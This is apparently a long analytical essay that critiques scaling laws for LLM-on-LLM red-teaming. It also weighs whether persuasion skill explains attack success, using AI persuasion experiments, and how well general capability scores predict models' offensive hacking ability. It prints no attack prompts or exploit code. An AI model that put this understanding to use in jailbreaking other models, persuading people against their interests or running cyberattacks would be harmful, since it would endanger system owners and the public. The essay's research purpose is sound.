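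The abstract of the first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, accurately describes the law as predicting success "for a fixed target". But the forecast about human attackers keeps the attacker fixed and changes the target, and the separate fits can't test the target half of the formula.

The gap can predict success against a new target only if all targets have roughly the same slope and intercept. The fitted slopes range from 0.92 to 2.31, and the intercepts from −4.15 to 2.98.

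Differences in slope between targets are the smaller problem. With 22 attackers and an R² of 0.64, a slope of 1.73 has a standard error of about 0.29. If all 27 targets in the table had the same true slope, independent errors of that size would typically produce estimates with a range of about 1.2. The observed range is 1.4. The errors are not independent, because the same attackers face every target, so the range expected by chance is probably smaller than 1.2. Even so, a common slope is a reasonable approximation.

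The intercept varies too much between targets for one value to fit them all. When attacker and target have equal scores, the lowest intercept (−4.15) gives a success rate of 1.6% and the highest (2.98) gives 95%. The published forecast for an attacker scoring 0.898 against a target scoring 0.95 was 11%. Varying the slope over its whole range gives forecasts from 7% to 18%, while varying the intercept gives forecasts from 0.4% to 84%. Sampling error can't explain a range that wide, though the four robust targets must account for much of the lower end.

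Each target's intercept works like a home advantage, and some are enormous. An intercept that varies so much between targets is better understood as part of the target's defence strength that the exam score failed to capture. It also includes anything else peculiar to that target's results, such as the judge's errors and how often repeated attempts succeed against it. Repetition can matter a great deal. When Chouldechova and colleagues put plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no attack method, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

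### Two targets from one family

Comparing related targets removes some of these differences. The study's targets include several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and these models presumably had similar safety training. The following comparison uses the fitted slopes and intercepts in Panfilov and colleagues' tables, but they do not make it themselves.

For an attacker that scores 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, the fitted curves predict a success rate of about 96% against the smallest Qwen2.5 target and 85% against the largest. The difference is about 1.3 logits, calculated from the unrounded rates. The two targets' own scores are about 2.2 logits apart, so a gap law with a shared slope of 2 would predict a difference of 4.4 logits. Under that law, an attacker that succeeds 96% of the time against the smallest target would succeed only about 21% of the time against the largest.

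The larger target is harder to attack, as the gap law predicts, but by much less than it predicts. A more flexible formula gives the attacker's and the target's scores separate slopes:

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = k_A\,C_i - k_T\,C_j + b$$

Subtracting one score from the other is right only if *k*_A and *k*_T are equal. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, *k*_T is about 1.3/2.2, or 0.6, so an extra logit of capability in the target matters less than a third as much as an extra logit in the attacker.

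If that were true of models in general, the gap curve would be wrong to predict that the success rate stays constant when attackers and targets improve equally fast. With slopes of 2 and 0.6, it would rise. Suppose an attacker succeeds 31% of the time against an equally capable target, and the next generation of both scores one logit higher (0.88 instead of 0.73, for example). The logit of the success rate increases by 1.4, so the new attacker succeeds against the new target 65% of the time.

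The main reason to be cautious about this calculation is that 96% is close to the ceiling. Adding 4.4 logits to the largest target's 85%, as the shared slope implies, gives a prediction of 99.8% against the smallest target. The fitted curve is only about 4 percentage points below that, or two requests out of 50. A judge that missed 4% of real successes would produce the whole difference, and so might a very small model that tried to comply but couldn't write a usable answer. Near 100%, small errors in the success rate cause large changes in logits, so weaker attackers, which fail more often against both targets, would provide a better comparison.

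Both percentages are also fitted values rather than observed results. Since each target has its own slope, the answer would be somewhat different for an attacker with a different score. One pair of targets from one family can't establish the value of *k*_T for all the others.

The full table of fits offers a better check. If the formula with two slopes is right, a target's fitted intercept should be

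$$b_j = b + (k_A - k_T)\,C_j$$

apart from noise. Researchers could plot the intercepts against the targets' scores. A flat line would support the gap law. If the line rose as steeply as *k*_A, the target's capability would make no difference to attack success. The Qwen2.5 comparison points to something in between, since with a slope of 2 for both targets, the largest would need an intercept about 3 higher than the smallest. The ceiling could distort this plot as well, so it should leave out targets against which nearly every attack succeeds.

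### The choice of gap

Even if subtraction is justified, what we subtract matters. The following table compares two pairs of models. In each pair, the attacker scores ten percentage points higher.

| Definition of the gap | Attacker 0.50, target 0.40 | Attacker 0.95, target 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the scores | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of the scores | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Target's errors divided by attacker's | 1.2 | 3.0 |
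| Difference between the logits | 0.41 | 1.21 |

Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions of the capability gap. The stronger pair has the same gap by the first definition, a smaller one by the second, and a much larger one by the other two. The published curve uses the difference between logits.

Researchers have to fit many targets together to find out whether subtraction is the right way to combine two scores. When they fit one target at a time, the target's score is a constant, so subtracting it only shifts the attacker's score and dividing by it only rescales the attacker's score. The fitted slope and intercept can make up for either change, so "attacker minus target" and "attacker divided by target" give identical predictions and an identical R². Comparing definitions one target at a time can still show whether the attacker's score works better raw or as a logit.

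The logit has problems at both ends of MMLU-Pro. At the low end, a model that knows nothing still scores about 10% by guessing among ten options, so its logit is −2.2 instead of minus infinity. Exam designers handle this with a guessing parameter, which sets the lowest expected score at the chance level. This correction reduces a target's score of 0.15 to about 0.056 and its logit from −1.7 to −2.8. With both scores corrected, the gap between this target and an attacker that scores 0.50 grows from 1.7 to 2.6. The slopes for weak targets and attackers therefore depend partly on whether the scores were corrected for guessing.

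Wrong answer keys limit scores at the top of the scale. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an audit of nine benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, that used statistical checks to find suspicious questions. Among the 50 most suspicious, experts confirmed up to 42 as invalid. If 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%, and so does a far more capable one. As the best models approach that limit, the gaps between their scores shrink towards zero, and the curve predicts the same success rate for all of them even if they differ greatly as attackers.

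A gap between two scores is also less precise than either score, because it combines the errors in both. If two models score 0.90 and 0.95, each with a standard error of one percentage point, the gap is only 0.75 logits, with a standard error of about 0.24.

### People on the same scale

The forecast about human attackers places a person at 0.898 on a scale built from language models' results. This assumes that a score means the same thing for a person as for a model (measurement invariance), which is much less plausible than assuming it means the same thing for two models. No individual is an expert in all 14 of MMLU-Pro's subjects, so a skilled human attacker might get a mediocre score yet manipulate a chatbot better than any model with the same score.

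The error could be large. If a person who scored 0.60 attacked as well as a model that scored 0.90, the curve would understate that person's capability by 1.8 logits. With a slope of 1.73, it would predict a success rate of 31% when the true rate was 91%.

Tests designed for people have already failed such checks when researchers gave them to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models given a standard personality questionnaire tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which shifted results by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers also lacked the five-factor structure found in people, even where the usual measure of internal consistency was good. MMLU-Pro is very different from a personality questionnaire because its questions have right answers, but the result shows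 that a test can look reliable in a new population without measuring the same thing there.

Researchers could avoid the exam by having people and models attack the same targets. Each person would then get the capability score of the models that succeed as often as they do.

### Forecasting without a perfect scale

A defender of the gap curve can reply that this standard is too demanding, since few useful measures would pass a strict Rasch test. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a long dispute about whether they need to. One school discards questions until the rest fit the Rasch model, while the other accepts unequal slopes and considers a score that fits the data good enough for ranking and selection. On the second view, the gap is a rough proxy and should be judged by the size of its errors. If more capable targets are usually harder to attack, even a badly scaled gap will contain some information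 about a target that nobody has attacked yet.

This is a good argument, but it works only if the gap predicts results for new targets. To test that, researchers should fit the curve to some targets and predict success against the others from their MMLU-Pro scores alone. Holding out random attacker–target pairs isn't enough, because the remaining pairs would reveal how robust each target is. Researchers should also hold out whole model families, since results for one Qwen2.5 model help a lot in predicting another's. Kearns used a similar approach for benchmark scores, judging models of capability by how well they predicted held-out benchmarks. The version that separated capability from both model size and measurement error predicted them better than the observational scaling laws did.

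This test would need to compare the gap curve with two other forecasts. The first uses only the attacker's score and assumes that every new target is average. If the gap curve is no more accurate than this forecast, the target's score adds nothing useful. The second uses the formula with separate slopes for the attacker and the target. If it is clearly more accurate than the gap curve, both models' capabilities matter, but subtraction is the wrong way to combine their scores. The Qwen2.5 comparison weakly suggests this outcome. All three forecasts should be judged by their errors in percentage points, and the targets should include some with unusually good safeguards.

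Researchers could also test whether the attack results fit a subtraction without using a capability score. If success depends on an attack strength minus a defence strength, measured in any units, the results must obey a rule called double cancellation. Suppose attacker 1 does better against target 2 than attacker 2 does against target 1, and attacker 2 does better against target 3 than attacker 3 does against target 2. Then attacker 1 must do better against target 3 than attacker 3 does against target 1. If it clearly does worse, no set of attack and defence strengths can reproduce the results.

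Psychologists can rarely check this rule directly, because people remember questions they have seen before. A language model can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat every attack until the success rates are precise enough. They could start with the existing results, which cover several hundred pairs, but with 50 requests per pair, many apparent violations would be due to chance. If the rule held, subtraction would make sense for some pair of attacker and target strengths. Researchers would still need the forecasts for new targets to judge whether MMLU-Pro measures either strength.

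## Whether social skill predicts attack success better

Panfilov and colleagues also compared attackers' success with their scores on individual parts of MMLU-Pro and on other benchmarks. Nearly all the correlations were high, as one would expect given the general factor. They were highest for the social-science parts and generally weaker for the science and engineering parts. If good attackers owe their success to social skill, a test of that skill might predict attack success better than a general score.

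The first version of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* says the pattern suggests that effective attackers "might rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness". Its conclusion states without qualification that social-science-related skills "drive attack strength more than STEM knowledge". The revision only speculates about psychological insight, and these correlations can't support a stronger claim.

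### What a psychology question measures

A multiple-choice question about psychology tests whether a model can recognise the right answer among ten, whereas persuading somebody requires it to write a message, interpret the reply and decide what to try next. A model could know the research on obedience thoroughly and still write emails that nobody would answer. Knowledge and persuasive skill probably correlate across models, since both should improve with general ability, but a measure of social skill would have to exclude the effect of general ability.

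The weaker correlations with science may also have little to do with social skill. Many science and engineering questions require calculation, and some developers train their models heavily on mathematics. That training can raise a model's science score without making it a better attacker. The social-science score would then predict attack success better only because it measures general ability more accurately.

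### Comparing two correlations from the same attackers

The correlations could also differ by chance. Suppose attack success correlates at 0.92 with social-science scores and at 0.87 with science scores. With 22 attackers, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.81 to 0.97 and 0.71 to 0.94, which overlap a great deal. The difference could still be real despite this overlap, because both correlations come from the same attackers. An attacker that does unexpectedly well affects both correlations, and much of this effect cancels out when we subtract one from the other.

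Steiger (1980), in *Tests for comparing elements of a correlation matrix*, reviewed the methods for this situation, including the case where a researcher wants to know whether two predictors correlate equally with an outcome. One of the standard methods is a test that E. J. Williams published in 1959, for which MRC CBU's *Comparing pairs of correlations* provides software code. Let *A* be attack success, *S* the social-science score and *E* the science and engineering score. For *n* attackers,

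$$t = (r_{AS} - r_{AE})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{SE})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,D + \bar{r}^{\,2}\,(1-r_{SE})^3}}$$

where *r̄* is the average of the two correlations being compared, and

$$D = 1 - r_{AS}^2 - r_{AE}^2 - r_{SE}^2 + 2\,r_{AS}\,r_{AE}\,r_{SE}$$

If the true correlations were equal, a test with 22 attackers would give a *t* above about 2.1 or below about −2.1 less than 5% of the time.

The answer depends on *r*_SE, the correlation between the two predictors. If it is 0.90, *t* is about 1.3, and the difference between 0.92 and 0.87 could easily be chance. At 0.95, *t* is 1.8, and at 0.97 it is 2.3, which is statistically significant. Steiger's own method, which *Calculation for the Test of the Difference* (2013) implements as an online calculator, first converts the correlations to a scale on which their errors are closer to a normal distribution. It gives almost the same results here.

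Anyone could calculate the real *r*_SE for these attackers if their per-subject MMLU-Pro scores were published. Without *r*_SE, we can't tell whether the two correlations with attack success differ by more than chance.

Even a *t* of 2.3 would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared attack success with several benchmarks and one of them had to rank highest. Ten independent comparisons with no true differences would have about a 27% chance of producing at least one *t* that large. If the true values were 0.92, 0.87 and 0.90, a study would need nearly 100 independent attackers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

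### Holding general ability constant

Even a real difference between the correlations would not show that social skill matters. Suppose attack success depends only on general ability and noise, with a loading of 0.943 on the general factor, and the social-science and science scores have loadings of 0.976 and 0.923. Multiplying the loadings in pairs shows that attack success would correlate 0.92 with the social-science score and 0.87 with the science score, and the two scores would correlate 0.90 with each other. These are the same values as in the example above, although here social skill has no influence on attacks.

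Partial correlation seems to offer a better test. It measures how closely two variables are related after removing what a third can predict of each. For attack success and the social-science score, with the science score held constant, it is

$$r_{AS \cdot E} = \frac{r_{AS} - r_{AE}\,r_{SE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AE}^2)(1-r_{SE}^2)}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.87 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1-0.87^2)(1-0.90^2)}} \approx 0.64$$

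With 22 attackers, a partial correlation of 0.64 is highly significant. In this example, though, social skill has no effect on attack success. The science score is an imperfect measure of general ability, so attackers with equal science scores still differ in general ability, and the social-science score reflects that difference. If we could hold general ability itself constant, the partial correlation would be zero.

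Partial correlation is therefore the right method only with a good enough control. A general score built from many other benchmarks would be much better than the science part of one exam. A bifactor model goes further and separates general from specific ability at the level of single questions. Researchers could add attack success to such a model as an outcome:

$$A_i = a\,g_i + c\,s_i + e_i$$

Here *g* is an attacker's general ability, *s* is its specific ability on social-science questions, and *e* is everything else. The model makes *g* and *s* uncorrelated, so *c* measures what the specific ability contributes by itself. If *c* is zero, general ability alone explains the social-science correlation.

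Twenty-two attackers are far too few to fit the whole statistical model, but researchers could estimate *g* and *s* from the answers of thousands of language models, much as Hardy and colleagues did with a public leaderboard, and use the attackers only to estimate *a* and *c*. The specific ability in the equation would still be skill at answering questions about social science, so researchers would have to measure persuasion itself to learn about it.

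### Experiments on persuading people

Researchers have measured persuasion directly in large experiments on political opinions. The earliest of three, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. Bigger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the returns diminished sharply. The best models at the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

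Larger models seemed to do better because they completed the task, meaning they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once a model can do that reliably, more general ability may add little to a single message. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar limit among small models in one study, where the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at changing how persuasively it wrote when told to.

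A model can't respond to objections in a single message, so *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About two fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

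The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions. Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. The reward model in the table is a second model that predicts which of at least 12 possible replies will change the participant's opinion most, and the system sends that reply.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
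|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical post-training | +1.83 |
| Ten times the training compute, models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward model chooses the replies, two open models | +2.32 |
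| Reward model chooses the replies, developers' own models | +0.63 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations, two open models | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to provide information, compared with a basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 |

### Size and training compared

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the persuasive power of current and near-future models will probably depend more on post-training and instructions than on size. In support of this, the newer of two GPT-4o versions was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, although the two are thought to be the same size. Persuasiveness increased by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get the same improvement from size alone.

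But size mattered more across the whole range of models. The largest model, Grok-3, had about 64,000 times the compute of the smallest, which corresponds to 7.6 points, more than any effect of training or instructions in the table. It had only about twelve times the compute of GPT-4o, which corresponds to 1.7 points, and it was less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, at 9.05 points against 11.76. This looks like range restriction, since the strongest models differ less in size and other differences can easily outweigh it.

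Compute is also only a rough substitute for a general capability score, because post-training can improve a model's reasoning and knowledge as well as its persuasiveness. The newer GPT-4o may have been more capable in general, so although comparing the two versions shows that size is a poor guide among similar models, it doesn't show that a general capability score would be equally poor.

The reward model is better evidence for a specific ability, because picking replies for their persuasive effect would not obviously improve a system's answers to science questions. It raised the persuasiveness of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as the older GPT-4o. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so a larger model was choosing the small model's replies. The result therefore doesn't show that a small model can be as persuasive as a far larger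 one on its own, although it is usually read that way. A general score for this attacker would have to cover both models together.

Judgement of this kind may matter less against models than against people. In the first version of their paper, Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers fixed and changed the model that rated their attempts. A better judge raised the success rate when only the top-rated attempt counted, but made almost no difference when a success on any of the 25 attempts counted. An attacker can often try again against a chatbot, so it doesn't need to know in advance which attempt will work, but a bank clerk who has received one suspicious message is likely to be more careful with the next.

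### Facts more than psychology

The experiment also tests psychological insight fairly directly. The researchers told some models to use strategies from research on persuasion, such as moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, another such strategy, both did significantly worse than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain one.

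Strategies whose conversations contained more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Some of the claims were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Still, the results make psychological insight a less likely explanation for persuasive success. A model that can quickly produce many relevant claims has an advantage, and this ability seems closer to broad knowledge and fluency than to understanding people.

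The latest experiments support the same conclusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared human persuaders with AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, AI changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

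The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. They changed both together, so it is unclear which mattered more, but the result makes superior social insight an unlikely reason for AI's lead over people. All the models can write quickly, so speed is little help in predicting which will be the best attacker.

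Persuasive skill seems to be a stable trait among people. Before the main experiment, 1,154 people competed in a four-round persuasion tournament, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth back. In new conversations, those who returned changed opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary participants. The returning group also had better pay, prizes and more practice, which could explain part of the difference. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the winners were especially persuasive or just generally able. A tournament for language models would be easier to interpret, since most of them already have benchmark results.

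Changing someone's opinion about public policy is also very different from obtaining their password. Participants knew they were in a study and lost nothing by agreeing. The last of the 2026 experiments came closer to a real attack, because people could give real money to the charity Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. That shows an effect on behaviour as well as on stated opinions, but a model's ability to win support for a real charity may be a poor predictor of its success with a fraudulent one, where the victim has reason to be suspicious.

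### Testing whether social skill adds anything

Researchers could measure social skill by how much each attacker changes people's opinions when all attackers have the same instructions and length limit. They could then test whether adding this measure to the general score improves predictions of attack success for attackers not used to fit the prediction model.

Twenty-two attackers would again be too few unless the effect were large. They would give an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.58 between persuasion and attack success, with the general score held constant. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.4 would take nearly 50 attackers. A correlation of that size would reduce the typical error in predicting attack success by only about 8%, although the improvement could be larger among models with nearly equal general scores.

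An experiment could test this with fewer models. Researchers could run the same attacker with and without a reward model trained to choose persuasive replies, and check that the attacker's benchmark results stay the same. A reward model that chooses clear replies could serve as a control, because discarding the worst of 12 replies might help an attacker whatever the criterion. If selecting for persuasion made the attacker more successful against other models than selecting for clarity, the capability-gap curve would need a second term for persuasive skill. If it helped only against people, persuasion would belong in forecasts of fraud and manipulation, and the correlation between attack success and results on social-science questions would probably have another cause.

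## General scores and hacking ability

Attacks on computer systems are a good test of a general capability score, because they clearly succeed or fail and several organisations have measured many of the same models. General scores predict hacking ability fairly well when the models' scores are far apart. They are less reliable when the scores are similar, especially for operations that take dozens of steps.

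### A score for cybersecurity alone

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI applies the method of the general index to cybersecurity benchmarks. The version in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most test whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a system to do something unauthorised. Only one is explicitly about defence, so the Cyber-ECI mainly measures attacking ability.

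Epoch AI puts its scores for single domains on the same scale as its general index. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index, which means it does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. We can read cyber scores the same way. They are also a fairer test of the general index than mathematics scores, because the index includes all the mathematics benchmarks but not many of the cyber ones.

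Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. Its cyber score was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview was probably better at hacking, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

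The 7-month figure applies only to the version those organisations received. Some testers had used an earlier internal version, whose cyber ability was very close to GPT-5.5's. Two versions with the same name can therefore differ by months of progress, so comparing cyber and general scores is fair only if both come from the same version.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the general index

Epoch AI's general scores from September 2026 do not include Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 159.2 on Anthropic's own variant of the index, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. That variant relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about Epoch, warns that the variant's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The similar score of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, 158.7, is therefore not good evidence that the two models were equal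 in general capability and differed only in hacking.

The closest substitute for Mythos Preview is Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic described it as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. When Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, the general trend was at about 159.5 and rising by about 14 points a year, so a model scoring 162.5 would have been about two and a half months ahead. Given the interval around Fable 5's score, the lead could be anywhere from zero to five months. Fable 5 is an imperfect substitute because it came out two months after Mythos Preview and its safeguards may have lowered its score.

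Mythos Preview was therefore probably further ahead in hacking than in general capability, but some of its lead in hacking may come from being a more capable model overall. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* similarly argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

GPT-5.5's general score was about five weeks behind the trend at release, with an uncertainty interval from three months behind to one month ahead. Its cyber score was about three months ahead of the trend. This suggests that GPT-5.5 was somewhat better at hacking than you would expect from its general score. However, Epoch based the general trend only on models that held the record when they came out, which included GPT-5.5 Pro but not ordinary GPT-5.5. Part of the difference may therefore come from how Epoch drew the two trends.

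### Models with similar general scores

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several models with similar scores on the general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks that each require a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table lists AISI's findings alongside Epoch's general scores.

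| Model | General score | Narrow tasks | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 149.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Similar to DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | Similar to GLM-5.2 | Further than GLM-5.2 |

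The general score predicts performance on the narrow tasks well. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have general scores less than a point apart and performed about equally. GLM-5.2 did slightly better than expected from its score, matching a model three points above it.

DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same general score and similar results on short hacking tasks, but they performed differently on the 32-step attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a general score of only 146.9, while Opus 4.5 got about as far as GLM-5.2. AISI considers this comparison weaker than the one on narrow tasks because it uses few simulated networks. AISI also did not adapt its setup to DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

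DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro in August 2026 with a general score of 155.2, six points higher than the score of the version AISI tested. Using the updated version's score would have hidden the result.

Four models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. Epoch publishes general and cyber scores for many models, so researchers could predict each model's cyber score from its general score and release date, using a fit to the other models. The size of the errors would show how much a separate cyber test adds.

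### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, looks like the strongest example of a model that is much weaker at hacking than in general. Its general score is 157.3, close to GPT-5.5's 158.7. But in a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

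Those American models probably had higher general scores too. Two of the strongest at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored 161.1 and 162.5. Kimi K3 was 4 or 5 points behind, which is three or four months of progress, so we should expect it to do worse.

GPT-5.5 is a fairer comparison. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for Kimi K3. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce that difference. The general score also correctly ranks Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, which scored five points lower and completed 11 steps on average.

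Kimi K3's results at writing exploits are harder to explain. ExploitBench tests whether models can use 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means running any code they choose on the target. The leading models succeeded on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 succeeded on none. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty, so Kimi K3's true rate could be a little above zero but not close to half. Comparing Kimi K3 with GPT-5.5 on this benchmark would show how much of the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models comes from general capability.

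The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, as a possible cause. If the other model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few examples to learn from. This is only a hypothesis, and Kimi K3's general score may instead be too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

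Open-weight models have since improved, and Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 now has the highest Cyber-ECI among them. On the general index, Kimi K3 in July reached a level that closed models had first passed about four and a half months earlier. The 6-7 month lag in hacking may therefore be a little longer than the general lag, though these figures come from different models at different times.

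In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 had autonomously hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. This task is different from ExploitBench, but the result shows how quickly Kimi K3's failures stopped being typical of open-weight models.

### Similar growth rates

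Time horizons offer another way to compare hacking with broader ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, based on METR's data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method with a 50% success rate and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024.

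The general index is rising at a similar pace, by 14 points a year. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still holds, the current rise equals a doubling every 4.3 months.

These rates are too uncertain for the differences between them to matter. AISI's estimate from only three months earlier was 8 months, and leaving out any single model moves the later estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend and completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tasks can no longer measure the models' limits.

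The horizon lengths are even less certain than their growth rates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that found a doubling time of about 5 months, close to Lyptus's figure. But that study put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes, whereas Lyptus found about three hours for models released eight months later. At either study's growth rate, the horizon would have reached only about 15 to 20 minutes in those eight months, so most of the difference must come from how the studies measured it.

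Hacking and general ability could grow at exactly the same rate without the most capable model being the best hacker. Suppose that two models come out every year. This year, model A can complete four-hour software tasks and one-hour hacking tasks, and model B can complete one-hour software tasks and four-hour hacking tasks. Next year's versions double all four figures. In both years, the average and maximum task lengths are the same for software as for hacking. But the model that is better at software is always worse at hacking, so anyone who used software results to identify the more dangerous model would choose the wrong one.

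Parallel trends are still useful for forecasting roughly how fast hacking will improve.

The Cyber-ECI isn't independent evidence that hacking ability and general capability grow at matching rates. Epoch scales each domain's scores to the level of the general index, so similar growth is partly a result of the method.

### The effect of a larger budget

A model's hacking ability also depends on how long it can work. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 2 million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours in the Lyptus study. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the results, reports that the horizon rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers repeated the failed tasks with 10 million tokens. If the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

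Some of this gain probably comes from the second attempt itself. A model that succeeds half the time on a task will succeed 75% of the time if it can retry once after failing, even with no extra tokens. A fair test would repeat the successful tasks as well, or give the model a second attempt with the original limit.

A larger token budget helps some models more than others. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks and up to 100 million on its simulated networks, and finds that recent models gain the most from higher limits. Two models that perform equally well with a small budget may therefore differ with a large one. Testers can't see this difference from a single general score unless they measure it at several budgets.

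Token prices also vary widely between models. At advertised prices, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. If a cheap model completed an attack 2% of the time and its attempts were independent, 70 attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would not help if the model always failed at the same step.

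### Security knowledge and practical skill

The Cyber-ECI is itself an average over several abilities, such as knowing about security, finding flaws in software, writing exploits for known flaws, and carrying out long operations. A model can be good at some of these and poor at others.

The largest difference seems to be between knowledge and practical hacking skill. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions and practical hacking exercises in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. They conclude that models score 70% to 89% on knowledge but only 20% to 50% in practice. Some of their own practical results are above that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of the easier exercises, and GPT-5 solved 60% of the simulated network exercises.

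A gap between two percentages is weak evidence anyway, because it depends on how hard the tests are. Easier exercises would make it disappear. The results for individual models are more informative:

| Model | Average of four knowledge tests | Cybench (practical exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 10% |
| alias1 | 77% | 31% |
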